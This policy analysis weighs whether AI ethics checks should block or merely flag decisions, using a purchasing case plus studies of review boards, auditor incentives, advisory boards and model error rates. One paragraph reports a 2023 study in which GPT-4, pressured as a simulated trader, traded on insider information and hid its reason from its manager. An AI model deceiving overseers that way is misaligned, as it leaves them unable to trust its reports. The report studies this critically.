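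Other studies give more direct evidence of inconsistency. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a sepsis project in which Italy and Israel had national guidance, yet only some of the centres in each country won approval. *Informed consent for MRI and fMRI research* found that even a single Canadian site had approved quite different plans for handling incidental findings, which are unexpected abnormalities in a brain scan. Local needs may explain differences between regions, but they are unlikely to explain differences within one site. However, the studies at that site differed from one another, so some of the variation may have been sensible.

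Review boards can also reduce inconsistency without automated checks. In the survey *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site. The most popular alternatives were a single designated committee and a joint review. The UK already sends each multi-site study to one committee, so researchers don't get contradictory answers, although the decision may still depend on which committee they get. Porsdam Mann and colleagues attribute part of the variation to the lack of a searchable record of past decisions, which a board could build without letting software block its decisions.

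### When the checker has a stake

Self-interest is a different problem, and it can be a large one. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution.

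People do fail to apply norms, sometimes very badly. But the remedy in Gujarat was to change who paid the auditors. If the authority dropped its purchasing officer's savings target, or had another department review her orders, it might gain much of what it hopes to get from software. A binding check should have to outperform that reformed office, which is harder than outperforming an officer with a bonus at stake.

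### Five experiments on trust in AI

Nyilasy and colleagues ran five experiments on whether people accept AI in this role. In the first four, each participant read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of upholding its ethical standards. The AI and the executive had the same training and tasks in these descriptions, which also made clear that the company could profit by cutting corners. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy from the company. The third experiment combined this rating with one of how appropriate the arrangement was.

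| Experiment | Participants | Company | AI in charge | Human in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259, after exclusions | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 396 students in Australia | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| | | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 299 | Banking | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 | Athletic shoes, nothing known about past conduct | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| | | Athletic shoes, had earlier put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

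The AI did better in every experiment, with a small advantage in the first (a quarter of a standard deviation) and a large one in the third (almost three quarters). The second experiment is the most relevant to binding checks, because its participants read that the company stops its operations when a decision is flagged. They still preferred to buy from the company that had put an AI in charge.

The proposed explanation is that people suspect humans, but not software, of ulterior motives. Participants in the third experiment did rate the AI lower for such motives, at 3.02 against 4.36 for the human. The fourth experiment was meant to test the explanation by telling some participants that the AI or executive had a record of putting money first. If suspicion explained the gap, this should have closed it, but the gap barely moved, from 0.32 to 0.30, and there was no sign of the predicted interaction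 (p = .957). Nyilasy and colleagues reply that participants still suspected the human more, whatever they had read. That is true, but it means the experiment never made the two equally suspect, so the explanation remains unproven. The bad record itself lowered scores for both the AI and the human by roughly 1.35 points.

In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans compared two candidates, an AI called Evalu8 and a human called Everett, on a slider from 0 (Everett) to 100 (Evalu8) to show which they thought would lead to more ethical outcomes. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be. Participants clearly distinguished moral compliance from moral decision-making, but both averages were below the midpoint. Answers varied widely enough that the group may have had no preference for the first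 job, but it clearly preferred the human for the second.

According to the paper's abstract, people rate AI above humans in compliance roles across all five studies, but the fifth study doesn't support that. One possible reason is that the earlier experiments compared the AI with an executive, whereas the fifth compared it with Everett, a man identified only by name. People may prefer software to someone with a bonus at stake but have no preference between software and an honest colleague.

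These experiments measure only what people think of AI. The participants were customers imagining a purchase, and no AI actually checked any suppliers. The experiments also didn't survey suppliers whose orders a machine had stopped. Public trust matters to an authority that wants its blocks accepted, but the authority still needs evidence that the check deserves that trust.

### The owner behind the check

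Software doesn't earn a bonus, but its owner may. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of human greed. Volkswagen's software carried out the cheating by recognising when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reducing its emissions during the test. The software did this consistently and had no motive of its own.

In the same way, a director who wants the cheap uniforms can raise the lower threshold until the order passes, without anyone having to overrule the check. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that employees might turn an AI into their own agent at the company's expense, but leave the problem to future research.

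An instruction can give a language model something like a stake in the outcome. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation and pressured it to make money. It often traded on an insider tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same, but it is a good reason to keep savings targets out of an evaluator's instructions.

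Defenders of the check can answer that one value set is easier to guard than two hundred purchasing officers. Changing a threshold leaves a record, and the authority can require two people to approve the change, as Arkin's governor did for the laws of war. This reply is strong when one of the two approvers is outside the purchasing office. But the value set is also a more attractive target, because whoever controls it can influence every order.

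Consistency has the same drawback. If two hundred officers each interpret "forced labour" for themselves, some will probably count a debt that traps a worker. A check with too narrow a definition will pass every order involving such a debt, and no inconsistency between its decisions will alert anyone to the mistake. Consistency alone can't show how often real checks are wrong.

### When advice became expensive

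Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the company had listened to the board before, keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool that collected data from social media. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required.

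Nine of the twelve members resigned. Smith then paused the project, MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) on the day of their statement. The pause was temporary, and by September 2023 Axon had bought a drone maker and replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives, The Markup found. Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, Edmonton's police were testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to the Associated Press story *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* in the Daily Herald. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate, while Friedman wants Axon to publish the evidence.

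The Axon case supports the claim that companies ignore advice that is costly to follow, but it fits the rest of the argument less well. Axon had never adopted a rule against armed drones, so the board was working out a new position, and a third of its members disagreed with the result. The Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* explains that the majority opposed the trial despite the safeguards Axon offered, partly because of deeper problems with policing. The board was making a moral decision, and a block would have given eight people the final say.

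Axon had adopted a norm of consulting the board first, and a simple check could enforce it by holding an announcement until someone records the consultation. But a chief executive can publish a post without going through the company's approval software. The public resignations achieved within days what the vote had not.

OpenAI offers a more ambiguous case. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI described the council's role as advisory. The council later unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but said the feature was still coming. The delay may have had less to do with the council than with OpenAI's age-detection system, which had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults.

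### Integrity software in Brazil and China

Brazil's ALICE is the best-documented case of software that helps stop bad purchases. It reads new public tenders every day and sends alerts about suspicious ones, but doesn't block them itself. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser* reports that the alerts go to more than 500 users, including auditors and prosecutors, and led to the suspension or cancellation of over R$9.7 billion in bids between 2019 and 2022. The financial benefit over the same years was R$1.3 billion.

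Both figures come from the comptroller general's office (CGU), which runs the system. A suspended tender may also go ahead later in corrected form. Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022), writing in the CGU's own journal, describe ALICE as a tool that alerts auditors and managers to possible problems.

Auditors act on only a small share of the alerts ALICE sends them. Leão, in a student thesis that relies on another author's figures, gives 983 alerts and 74 preventive audits for 2020, about one audit for every 13 alerts. Nova Lei Licitação, a procurement news site, reported 206 such audits since 2024, covering purchases worth R$25.57 billion and saving R$257 million, about 1% of the total. The Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts is testing a newer version with eight organisations. The court's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) claims a fourfold gain in productivity, but faster auditing doesn't necessarily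 prevent more wrongdoing.

If ALICE had blocked a tender at every alert in 2020, it would have stopped about 900 that the auditors did not audit. Some of those may have deserved to be blocked, but probably not most. The alerts are effective because they reach people who can have a tender suspended and who lose nothing if it is late. The purchasing authority could copy this by sending its doubtful verdicts to an outside auditor as well as to the head of purchasing, who needs the uniforms by November.

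Officials can turn off an automated check on their own conduct if they control it, as happened with China's "Zero Trust" system. The South China Morning Post reported in February 2019 that the system compared data from more than 150 government databases to find corrupt officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed it with the Communist Party's control bodies. It had reportedly caught 8,721 officials since 2012 while covering about 1% of the country's administrative area, but several local governments had turned it off. A researcher on the project suggested that officials there might not feel comfortable with the technology.

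It is plausible that they switched the system off because it worked, but this account comes largely from one newspaper's interviews with people who had built the system and had reason to think well of it. The builders also conceded that it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which is a legitimate reason for an official to dislike it.

A democratic owner can also release itself from a commitment. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusion rules of the country's sovereign wealth fund while a commission reviewed them, because the government feared that the rules could force the fund to sell some of the largest American technology companies. The rules had applied for two decades, but their potential cost had grown. The parliament may have been right to reconsider, since a rule for excluding arms makers and polluters may not suit a company that sells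 cloud storage worldwide. But a commitment that its owner can suspend once it gets expensive has the same weakness as advice. If the authority wants its block to hold, it has to make it slow to remove, for example by requiring a public vote and three months' notice.

### Overriding in public

If the problem with advice is that people can ignore it without consequence, the authority could add a consequence without giving the software a veto. It could let the head of purchasing overrule any verdict as long as she publishes her reasons.

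The British government has long had a human version of this. The senior civil servant in charge of a department's spending must object if a proposal is improper, unworkable or poor value for money. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving a written direction, which the department normally publishes. In 2015 the top official at the Cabinet Office objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity, because he doubted it was value for money. Two ministers directed him to pay, and the charity closed within weeks.

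The published direction didn't save the money, as a block would have done, but it made clear whose decision it was, and no one could blame the official. Some ministers presumably also drop a plan when they learn they would have to defend it in writing, a possible benefit that wouldn't appear in the record.

Publishing reasons does less good when nobody reads them. UK listed companies must either follow the corporate governance code or explain why they don't. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations with no useful information for investors. In the uniforms file, "operational requirements" would be just as uninformative.

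For most purchases, allowing overrides with published reasons probably provides much of the benefit of a block. Publication makes a breach embarrassing, and the override lets a good order through when the check is wrong. This works best if overrides are rare enough for a journalist or a trade union to read, and if the reasons appear before the contract is signed. A block is better when the harm would come before anyone could react, or when the person entitled to override gains from the breach. Even then, the block helps because someone else holds the power to proceed, and the authority could arrange that by requiring an outside signature along with the published reasons.

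### Refusals that automation removes

A second argument for binding checks starts from the fact that people sometimes refuse to do wrong. It doesn't depend on people being worse than software at following rules. Large wrongs have usually required many people, some of whom refused to take part. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If software takes over the work of soldiers and clerks, a leader no longer needs their consent.

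Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It observes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands" and worries that replacing those people with AI would remove a check. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic asks.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for the people they serve. They propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They consider this especially important in government, where officials who refuse unlawful orders are one of the limits on those in power.

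A little arithmetic shows what automation could remove. Suppose a wrong requires fifty people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The probability that at least one refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

If fifty copies of one model do the work instead, and all of them respond alike, the probability is only 5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the protection people provide, because they watch what their colleagues do and so don't act independently, and because a leader can often replace a single refuser. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock because a man in a lab coat told them to continue. Still, a refusal causes delay and creates a witness, and it may encourage the next person to refuse.

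A check with the power to block could restore some of the protection that human refusers provide. But superiors can't edit a human refuser's conscience, whereas a leader may control the check's values. If so, the check will refuse only what the leader has already decided not to do. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a partial solution by basing the check on law, since an agency head can't rewrite a statute alone. This helps less against a government that can change the law, or against a wrong that is legal. Anthropic builds refusal into the model itself, which protects the refusal from customers but leaves a great deal of power with the company that trains the model.

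Human refusal isn't always admirable. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage, and went to jail for five days. An automated check might do better than an official's conscience in such cases, because it would block a decision only on written grounds that others could challenge.

The two proposals also give a model less power than a block would. Anthropic's constitution describes a conscientious objector, who declines to take part but doesn't sabotage the project or stop others from doing it. If a model on those terms refuses to place the uniforms order, the purchasing officer can still place it herself. But if the authority has automated its ordering from tender to payment and no longer employs anyone who knows how to do it, the same refusal would stop the order, even though nobody decided to give the software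 the power to block it.

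## How often the verdicts are wrong, and what errors cost

If software blocks the uniforms order, it may keep the authority from paying for forced labour, or it may needlessly leave the staff in last year's uniforms. How much power a verdict should have depends on how often each outcome happens and how much it matters. Error rates are harder to measure for ethics checks than for a spam filter, because people first have to agree on what the right verdict would have been.

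### What counts as a wrong verdict

A check can misread the file, for example by reporting that the supplier has named its subcontractors when the field is blank. This is a factual mistake that anyone can confirm by opening the file. A check can also read the file correctly but misapply the norm. If the value set requires a labour audit within the past twelve months and the latest audit is fourteen months old, a verdict of "acceptable" is wrong, whether or not one agrees with the requirement.

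Neither test helps with the machinists' recruitment debts, where everyone knows the facts but the rule doesn't cover them. Researchers usually deal with such cases by asking a panel of people and counting a verdict as wrong if it differs from the panel's. But the panel may be mistaken or divided, and a different panel might have answered differently. Delphi's 92.8% score, for example, measured agreement with crowdworkers.

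This report defines false blocks and missed wrongs as errors under the value set. They include mistakes of fact and misapplied norms, but not verdicts that correctly apply a bad norm. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless readers know what the verdicts were compared with.

### Reading the documents

Most tests so far measure whether a model can find facts in a document, which a check has to do before it can judge anything. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had GPT-4 and GPT-4o extract information from Japanese clinical research documents in ten trials per item. Both models got the research design and the participants' risks and benefits right every time. On the study's objectives and background, GPT-4 was fully correct in three trials and GPT-4o in eight, and the remaining answers were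 partly correct. The errors could be small but important. One answer gave the cancer drug "trastuzumab" in place of "trastuzumab BS", a near-copy of it.

A single assessor judged the outputs without a verified set of answers, and both models are now outdated. Fukataki and colleagues also say they tested extraction, not ethical judgement.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* describes a similar test on participant information sheets, which tell people what they would be agreeing to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot answered 32 standard queries about six clinical trial applications. Claude was the most accurate and found the most deviations from the guidance. Two blinded reviewers rated 77.6% of its responses "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

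The guidance came from the UK's research regulator, the Health Research Authority. Its *Participant Information Quality Standards* require a sheet to explain its acronyms, use British English and say what the study is about, among other things. Checking a sheet against them is a modest form of moral compliance, but a sheet can meet such standards even if nobody should run the trial it describes.

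The largest test shows how misleading a good average can be. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (2026), Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to review consent forms at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. Before the company reuses data from a trial, someone has to check what the trial's consent form allows. The software retrieves the relevant passages and gives the model 21 questions, such as whether outside researchers may have the data. Most can be answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which means the form doesn't address the point.

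On 488 validation forms, 89.6% of the software's answers matched those of the company's experts. But only 186 forms, or 38%, had all 21 answers right, and someone deciding whether to release a trial's data needs the whole form to be right. The software got every answer right on 32 of 39 Polish forms but on only 6 of 51 South Korean ones. Translation may not explain the gap, because the forms may also have differed in content. Still, an authority that tests its check on domestic suppliers shouldn't assume the same error rate for foreign ones.

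One question was whether a form contained any other restriction on reuse. The software found a restriction in 10 of the 108 forms that had one, and wrongly reported one in 43 of the 380 forms that had none. The warning was practically worthless, because forms with a restriction were slightly less likely to get it (9.3%) than forms without one (11.3%). Accuracy was still 71.1% because most forms had no restriction, but software that always answered "no" would have scored 77.9%.

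The experts revised the instructions three times during the test, and accuracy on this question rose from 48.3% on the first 89 forms to 83.7% on the last 104. A newer model would probably do better. But the experts finalised the correct answers while comparing them with the software's output, which may have biased them towards it. Nobody measured how often the experts were wrong, although Amugongo and colleagues say that human reviewers also find such restrictions hard to spot.

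In nearly half of the wrong answers, the form didn't address the question, but the software answered "yes" or "no" anyway, each time quoting real text from the form. In the uniforms case, the same fault would lead the software to answer "acceptable" instead of "doubtful" and quote a real sentence from the bid, so a busy officer would have little reason to question the verdict.

### The right rule and the wrong conclusion

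A check can find the right facts and the right rule and still go wrong at the last step. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, tested this in a supermarket supply chain where software agents forecast demand and order stock. Before each important action, the agent had to look up the rules that applied, compare the action with them in writing, and proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a manager. The team ran four scenarios ten times each, with varied wording, and 38 of the 40 decisions were correct.

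In both failures, the agent retrieved the right rules and identified the conflict, but reached the wrong conclusion after an ambiguously phrased input. One failure involved a $45,000 order, although the rules required human approval for anything above $10,000. A single if-then rule would apply that limit correctly every time. Bandara and colleagues advise adding a fixed rule layer where an institution can't accept variation. The uniforms check should likewise use explicit rules for audit dates and exclusion lists, and a language model only for what the authority can't write as a rule.

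A reviewer also can't judge a verdict by which rules it cites, since both wrong decisions came with a written explanation that named the right rules.

Two errors in 40 is weak evidence of a low error rate. With 40 independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, and ten versions of one scenario aren't really independent. All 19 referrals to a manager were justified, but half of the runs needed one. In ordinary purchasing, where nearly all orders are fine, a check has far more chances to raise a false alarm.

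### Scores without a right answer

It's unclear what a model's full ethics review should be checked against. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj) compared reviews of a single research proposal by two trained ethicists, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with each model reviewing it five times. The researchers who wrote the proposal wanted to collect videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, but they had only three in common: biased data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten reports from the models, which were free to use at the time, included those three.

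This is encouraging, but the three shared issues are the most obvious ones. If the first ethicist's report were the answer key, the second ethicist would have missed two of five issues and raised seven false ones, yet nobody would conclude that the second ethicist was incompetent. The university's review board had approved the proposal as exempt from full review. Hey and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for a good ethics review and note that a good one may raise no issues. The model-written reports most often raised eight issues, which the authors attribute to the usual length of a chatbot's answer rather than to the proposal.

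Studies of AI ethical advice measure how popular the advice is instead of whether it is correct. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4, a model from 2023, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. In a pilot with 187 people, those who had to choose between the two answers without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy among them preferred it 55.5% of the time, but they were too few to rule out chance.

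In the main experiment, 642 participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when the sources were hidden and 46.8% when they were shown. The advice was the same in both cases, so people were responding at least partly to something other than its correctness. Meincke and colleagues also acknowledge that participants judged the substance and the writing together. A purchasing officer might find a wrong verdict very useful if it were clear and polite and let her place the order.

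Another approach is to compare the models with each other. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 short medical dilemmas, three times each, to five models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3-8B. On average, two models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time. Models answering at random with the same overall share of "yes" would have agreed about 53% of the time.

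The study had no answer key, so it can't be used to determine which model was right when they disagreed. It does show that a repeatable answer need not be a good one. Llama gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, yet it endorsed the proposed action only 16.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% to 44.4% for the other models. Claude refused to answer one dilemma in all three runs. An institution that makes verdicts binding has to decide beforehand whether a refusal lets the decision proceed, puts it on hold or blocks it.

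*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compares 12 newer frontier models, and later GPT-5.6 Sol, with physicians who chose between two recommendations in hypothetical cases. Doctors' judgement is a reasonable standard for many clinical choices, but a model that matches it perfectly will also repeat any mistakes in their priorities.

### When the wording changes the answer

A verdict should depend on the order, not on how the question is worded. Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested whether wording affects models' advice in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave several models moral dilemmas and reversed the question, so that "yes" meant acting in one version and not acting in the other. Most models leaned towards "no" in both versions, so their advice flipped with the wording. The human participants didn't show this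 bias.

Those models are older, and newer ones may be steadier. In the medical dilemmas, all five models said "no" more often than "yes", but the study phrased each question in only one direction, so it can't show whether the models rejected the proposals or were biased towards the word "no". The authority can easily test its own check by asking both "Does this order comply with the rule?" and "Does this order breach the rule?" If the check gives the same answer to both, the verdict should be "doubtful".

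A model's standing instructions also affect what it reports. When Fukataki and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed instructions, it listed two benefits to participants in every trial. With an ordinary prompt it listed three to eight, including cost-effective treatment and better quality of life. An ethics committee weighs benefits against risks, so a vague prompt could make the same study look more worthwhile.

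Changing the instructions to improve one answer can also make another less accurate. After the last revision in the consent-form study, average accuracy rose to 92.1%, but accuracy on the question of whether the data could support research on any medicine fell from 79.7% to 59.6%. Each round used different forms, which may explain part of the drop. An authority that rewords its instructions should still retest every norm, including those the change wasn't meant to affect.

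### When to block

Even a check with a known error rate doesn't tell an institution when to block. That also depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a decision is unacceptable, given everything the check has found. Let $H$ be the harm if an unacceptable decision passes, and $B$ the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Passing the decision has an expected cost of $pH$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$. Blocking is better when

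$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

The threshold for blocking depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If buying from a forced-labour factory is four times as bad as wrongly turning away a good supplier, the authority should block when $p$ is above 1/5. If the two are equally bad, it should block when $p$ is above 1/2. In research ethics, $B$ can be very large, because wrongly stopping a trial such as the one of milk feeds for premature babies could leave doctors using the worse practice for years. A committee would therefore need a much higher $p$ to block that trial than a purchasing office would need to block an order for shirts.

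The objection that forced labour shouldn't be weighed against late uniforms implies an infinite $H$ and a threshold of zero, so the authority would have to block every garment order that carries any risk. An authority that buys clothes has accepted some risk, whether or not it has written down a number. A better objection is that the formula adds up costs that fall on different people. The machinists bear most of $H$, while the supplier and the authority's staff bear most of $B$. The formula also assigns no cost to a correct block, although cancelling the order may cost the machinists their wages.

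The formula needs a real probability, and a score of 0.3 is one only if about three in ten of the orders with that score turn out to be unacceptable. A language model's stated confidence won't provide this. In the medical dilemmas, Gemini's median stated confidence was 0.95, yet its answer changed between runs in six of the 60 cases. Claude's median was 0.75, and the answers it gave never changed. Mitsuyama and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't calibrated probabilities of being right. An institution has to find the probabilities by recording scores, investigating a sample of the orders and counting how many at each score were unacceptable. It has to keep doing this once the check is in use, because accuracy in a test may not last.

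### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose the authority makes 1,000 purchases a year and 20 of them are unacceptable. Its check catches 90% of the unacceptable ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. These rates are invented, and they are far better than those for restrictions in the consent forms. The check correctly stops 18 purchases and wrongly stops 49 of the other 980. So it stops 67 in all, and the share of its blocks that are correct is

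$$\frac{18}{18+49} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three in four blocked suppliers have done nothing wrong under the value set, although the check catches nine in ten unacceptable purchases. Acceptable purchases outnumber unacceptable ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false blocks than there are unacceptable purchases to catch. The check's overall accuracy is 94.9%, while a check that passed every purchase would be 98% accurate without catching any unacceptable ones.

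The check prevents 18 wrongs but also makes 49 false blocks, so it does more good than harm if a missed wrong is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false block. Many people would say that forced labour is easily that bad. An officer reviewing a single blocked order should still assume that the supplier is probably innocent and treat it accordingly.

To raise the share of blocks that are correct above 27%, the authority should mainly reduce false alarms. If the check caught all 20 bad purchases but still stopped 5% of the good ones, the share would rise only to 29%. If it still caught 18 but stopped only 1% of the good ones, the share would rise to about 65%.

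The authority could also use the check only where unacceptable orders are common. Among 1,000 garment orders from high-risk regions, 200 might be unacceptable. The same check would then correctly stop 180 of them and wrongly stop 40 others, so 82% of its blocks would be correct. It may therefore be reasonable to let the check block garment orders but not office furniture orders, even if the software is identical. However, the authority needs evidence, such as past inspections, to identify where the risk is high. If it guesses from a country's reputation, most of the wrongly blocked orders will come from good suppliers there.

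### What a review changes

A flag replaces the cost of a false block with the cost of a review, $C$, which is usually much smaller. Putting $C$ in place of $B$ lowers the threshold to $C/(C+H)$. Strictly, the reviewer also spends time on the orders that turn out to be bad, so if she always reaches the right answer, a flag is better than letting the order pass when

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

and a block is better than a flag only when

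$$p > 1 - \frac{C}{B}$$

The uniforms check has used thresholds of 0.1 and 0.6 so far. If these are right, a review is a tenth as bad as a missed wrong and four tenths as bad as a false block, so a missed wrong is four times as bad as a false block. At that ratio, an authority without reviewers should block anything above 0.2. It would block the uniforms order, which is at 0.3, whereas an authority with reviewers should only hold the order for review.

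The results for the 1,000 purchases depend heavily on the reviewer. In the table, a false block counts as a loss of 1, a missed wrong as 4 and a review as 0.4, and reviewers are assumed to release every good order.

| Arrangement | Missed wrongs | False blocks | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Block | 2 | 49 | 0 | 57 |
| Flag, reviewer catches all 18 wrongs | 2 | 0 | 67 | 34.8 |
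| Flag, reviewer catches 9 of the 18 | 11 | 0 | 67 | 70.8 |

A flag with a perfect reviewer is clearly the best arrangement. But if the reviewer catches only half of the wrongs she sees, a flag does worse than a block and only slightly better than no check. With errors weighted this way, she has to catch about 69% for a flag to beat a block. Reviewers who release orders unread, as people with too many alerts tend to do, would fall far short of that.

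The authority can measure this figure by adding some known bad orders to the queue. If reviewers miss too many of them, it should reduce the number of false alarms before it considers a block.

### One model, many institutions

If a hundred authorities buy their check from the same vendor, they share its errors. Suppose all of them consider a factory that uses forced labour, and each check has a 10% chance of missing it. If the checks err independently, about ten authorities will buy from the factory and ninety won't, and the disagreement may lead somebody to look again. If all the authorities run the same model on the same documents, there is roughly a 90% chance that none will buy and a 10% chance that all will. The average number of bad purchases is ten in both cases, but in the shared case nobody sees any disagreement. A hundred "acceptable" verdicts may also look like strong evidence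 for the factory, though they contain only as much information as one.

False blocks do more harm too when authorities share a model. A good supplier that one authority wrongly rejects can still sell to the other ninety-nine, but if they all use the same model, it may lose every public customer and have to close. An authority that counts only its own late uniforms will therefore underestimate $B$ and block too readily. A researcher would face similar harm if every ethics committee in the country rejected their study for the same mistaken reason.

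Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. So competition between vendors may not provide independent checks, and the problem may get worse as models improve, even though they make fewer mistakes.

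The pattern may extend to matters of judgement. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports that ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 agreed more closely with each other than with human experts when rating research abstracts, and that their reliability fell sharply on the more subjective criteria. It recommends averaging a model's rating with others to make decisions more reliable. Averaging helps only to the extent that the raters make different mistakes, so adding a human to a model should help more than adding a second model, provided the human is competent and hasn't seen the model's verdict first.

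Models sometimes differ in useful ways. In the Sephora kids test, every GPT-4o report mentioned bias in the selection of subjects, and none of Claude's did. Suppose one check misses 10% of wrongs. If a second check also misses 10% and its errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of wrongs, but if it misses 60% of the wrongs the first one misses, both will miss 6%. If either check can block a decision, the authority also gets the false blocks from both. Before paying for a second check, the authority should measure how often it catches what the first one misses.

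The advantage of a shared model is that one correction can fix a mistake for every purchasing authority that uses it, whereas a hundred authorities with separate systems would each have to correct it themselves. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the authorities are badly placed to do so because they all get the same verdict. A wrongly blocked supplier has the best reason to look for the error, but can find it only if it knows why the check stopped the order.

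## Opacity: what is owed to those whose decisions are stopped

Even if everyone at the authority is honest, the garment company may never learn why the check stopped its order. The check's owner may keep how it works secret, or the check may be too complex for anyone to follow. The company may also get a clear written reason that had little effect on the verdict. People call all three problems opacity, but they need different remedies.

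### Secrecy, complexity and misleading reasons

A check may be opaque because its owner chooses to keep it secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker treated the formula as a trade secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult the score as long as it came with written warnings about its limits. The authority can end this kind of opacity by putting its norms, thresholds and instructions online, where any supplier can see that the check requires a labour audit from the past twelve months. It may have grounds for withholding a threshold, since a supplier who knows it can aim just below it, but it can still publish the threshold at any time.

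Publication helps much less with complexity. Some companies release the weights of their language models, the billions of numbers that determine the output, but a supplier who downloaded them still wouldn't understand the decision on its bid. Simpler rules help more, because a supplier can read an if-then rule on audit dates and see how it works. They can also be as accurate. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid found that a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which can use 137 pieces of information. But two facts probably aren't enough to detect signs of hidden subcontracting in a two-hundred-page bid.

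If the authority does need a complex check, an auditor can run it on a thousand past orders and count the errors without knowing how the check works. The public can then learn how good the check is overall, but the garment company still won't know why its own bid failed.

A misleading reason is hard to notice because it looks like transparency. Publishing it doesn't help, since the supplier has already read it. Explicit rules avoid the problem, because the rule that applied is the reason. To check a reason given by a language model, an auditor has to change the facts in the file and see whether the verdict changes as the stated reason implies.

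### The argument from reasons

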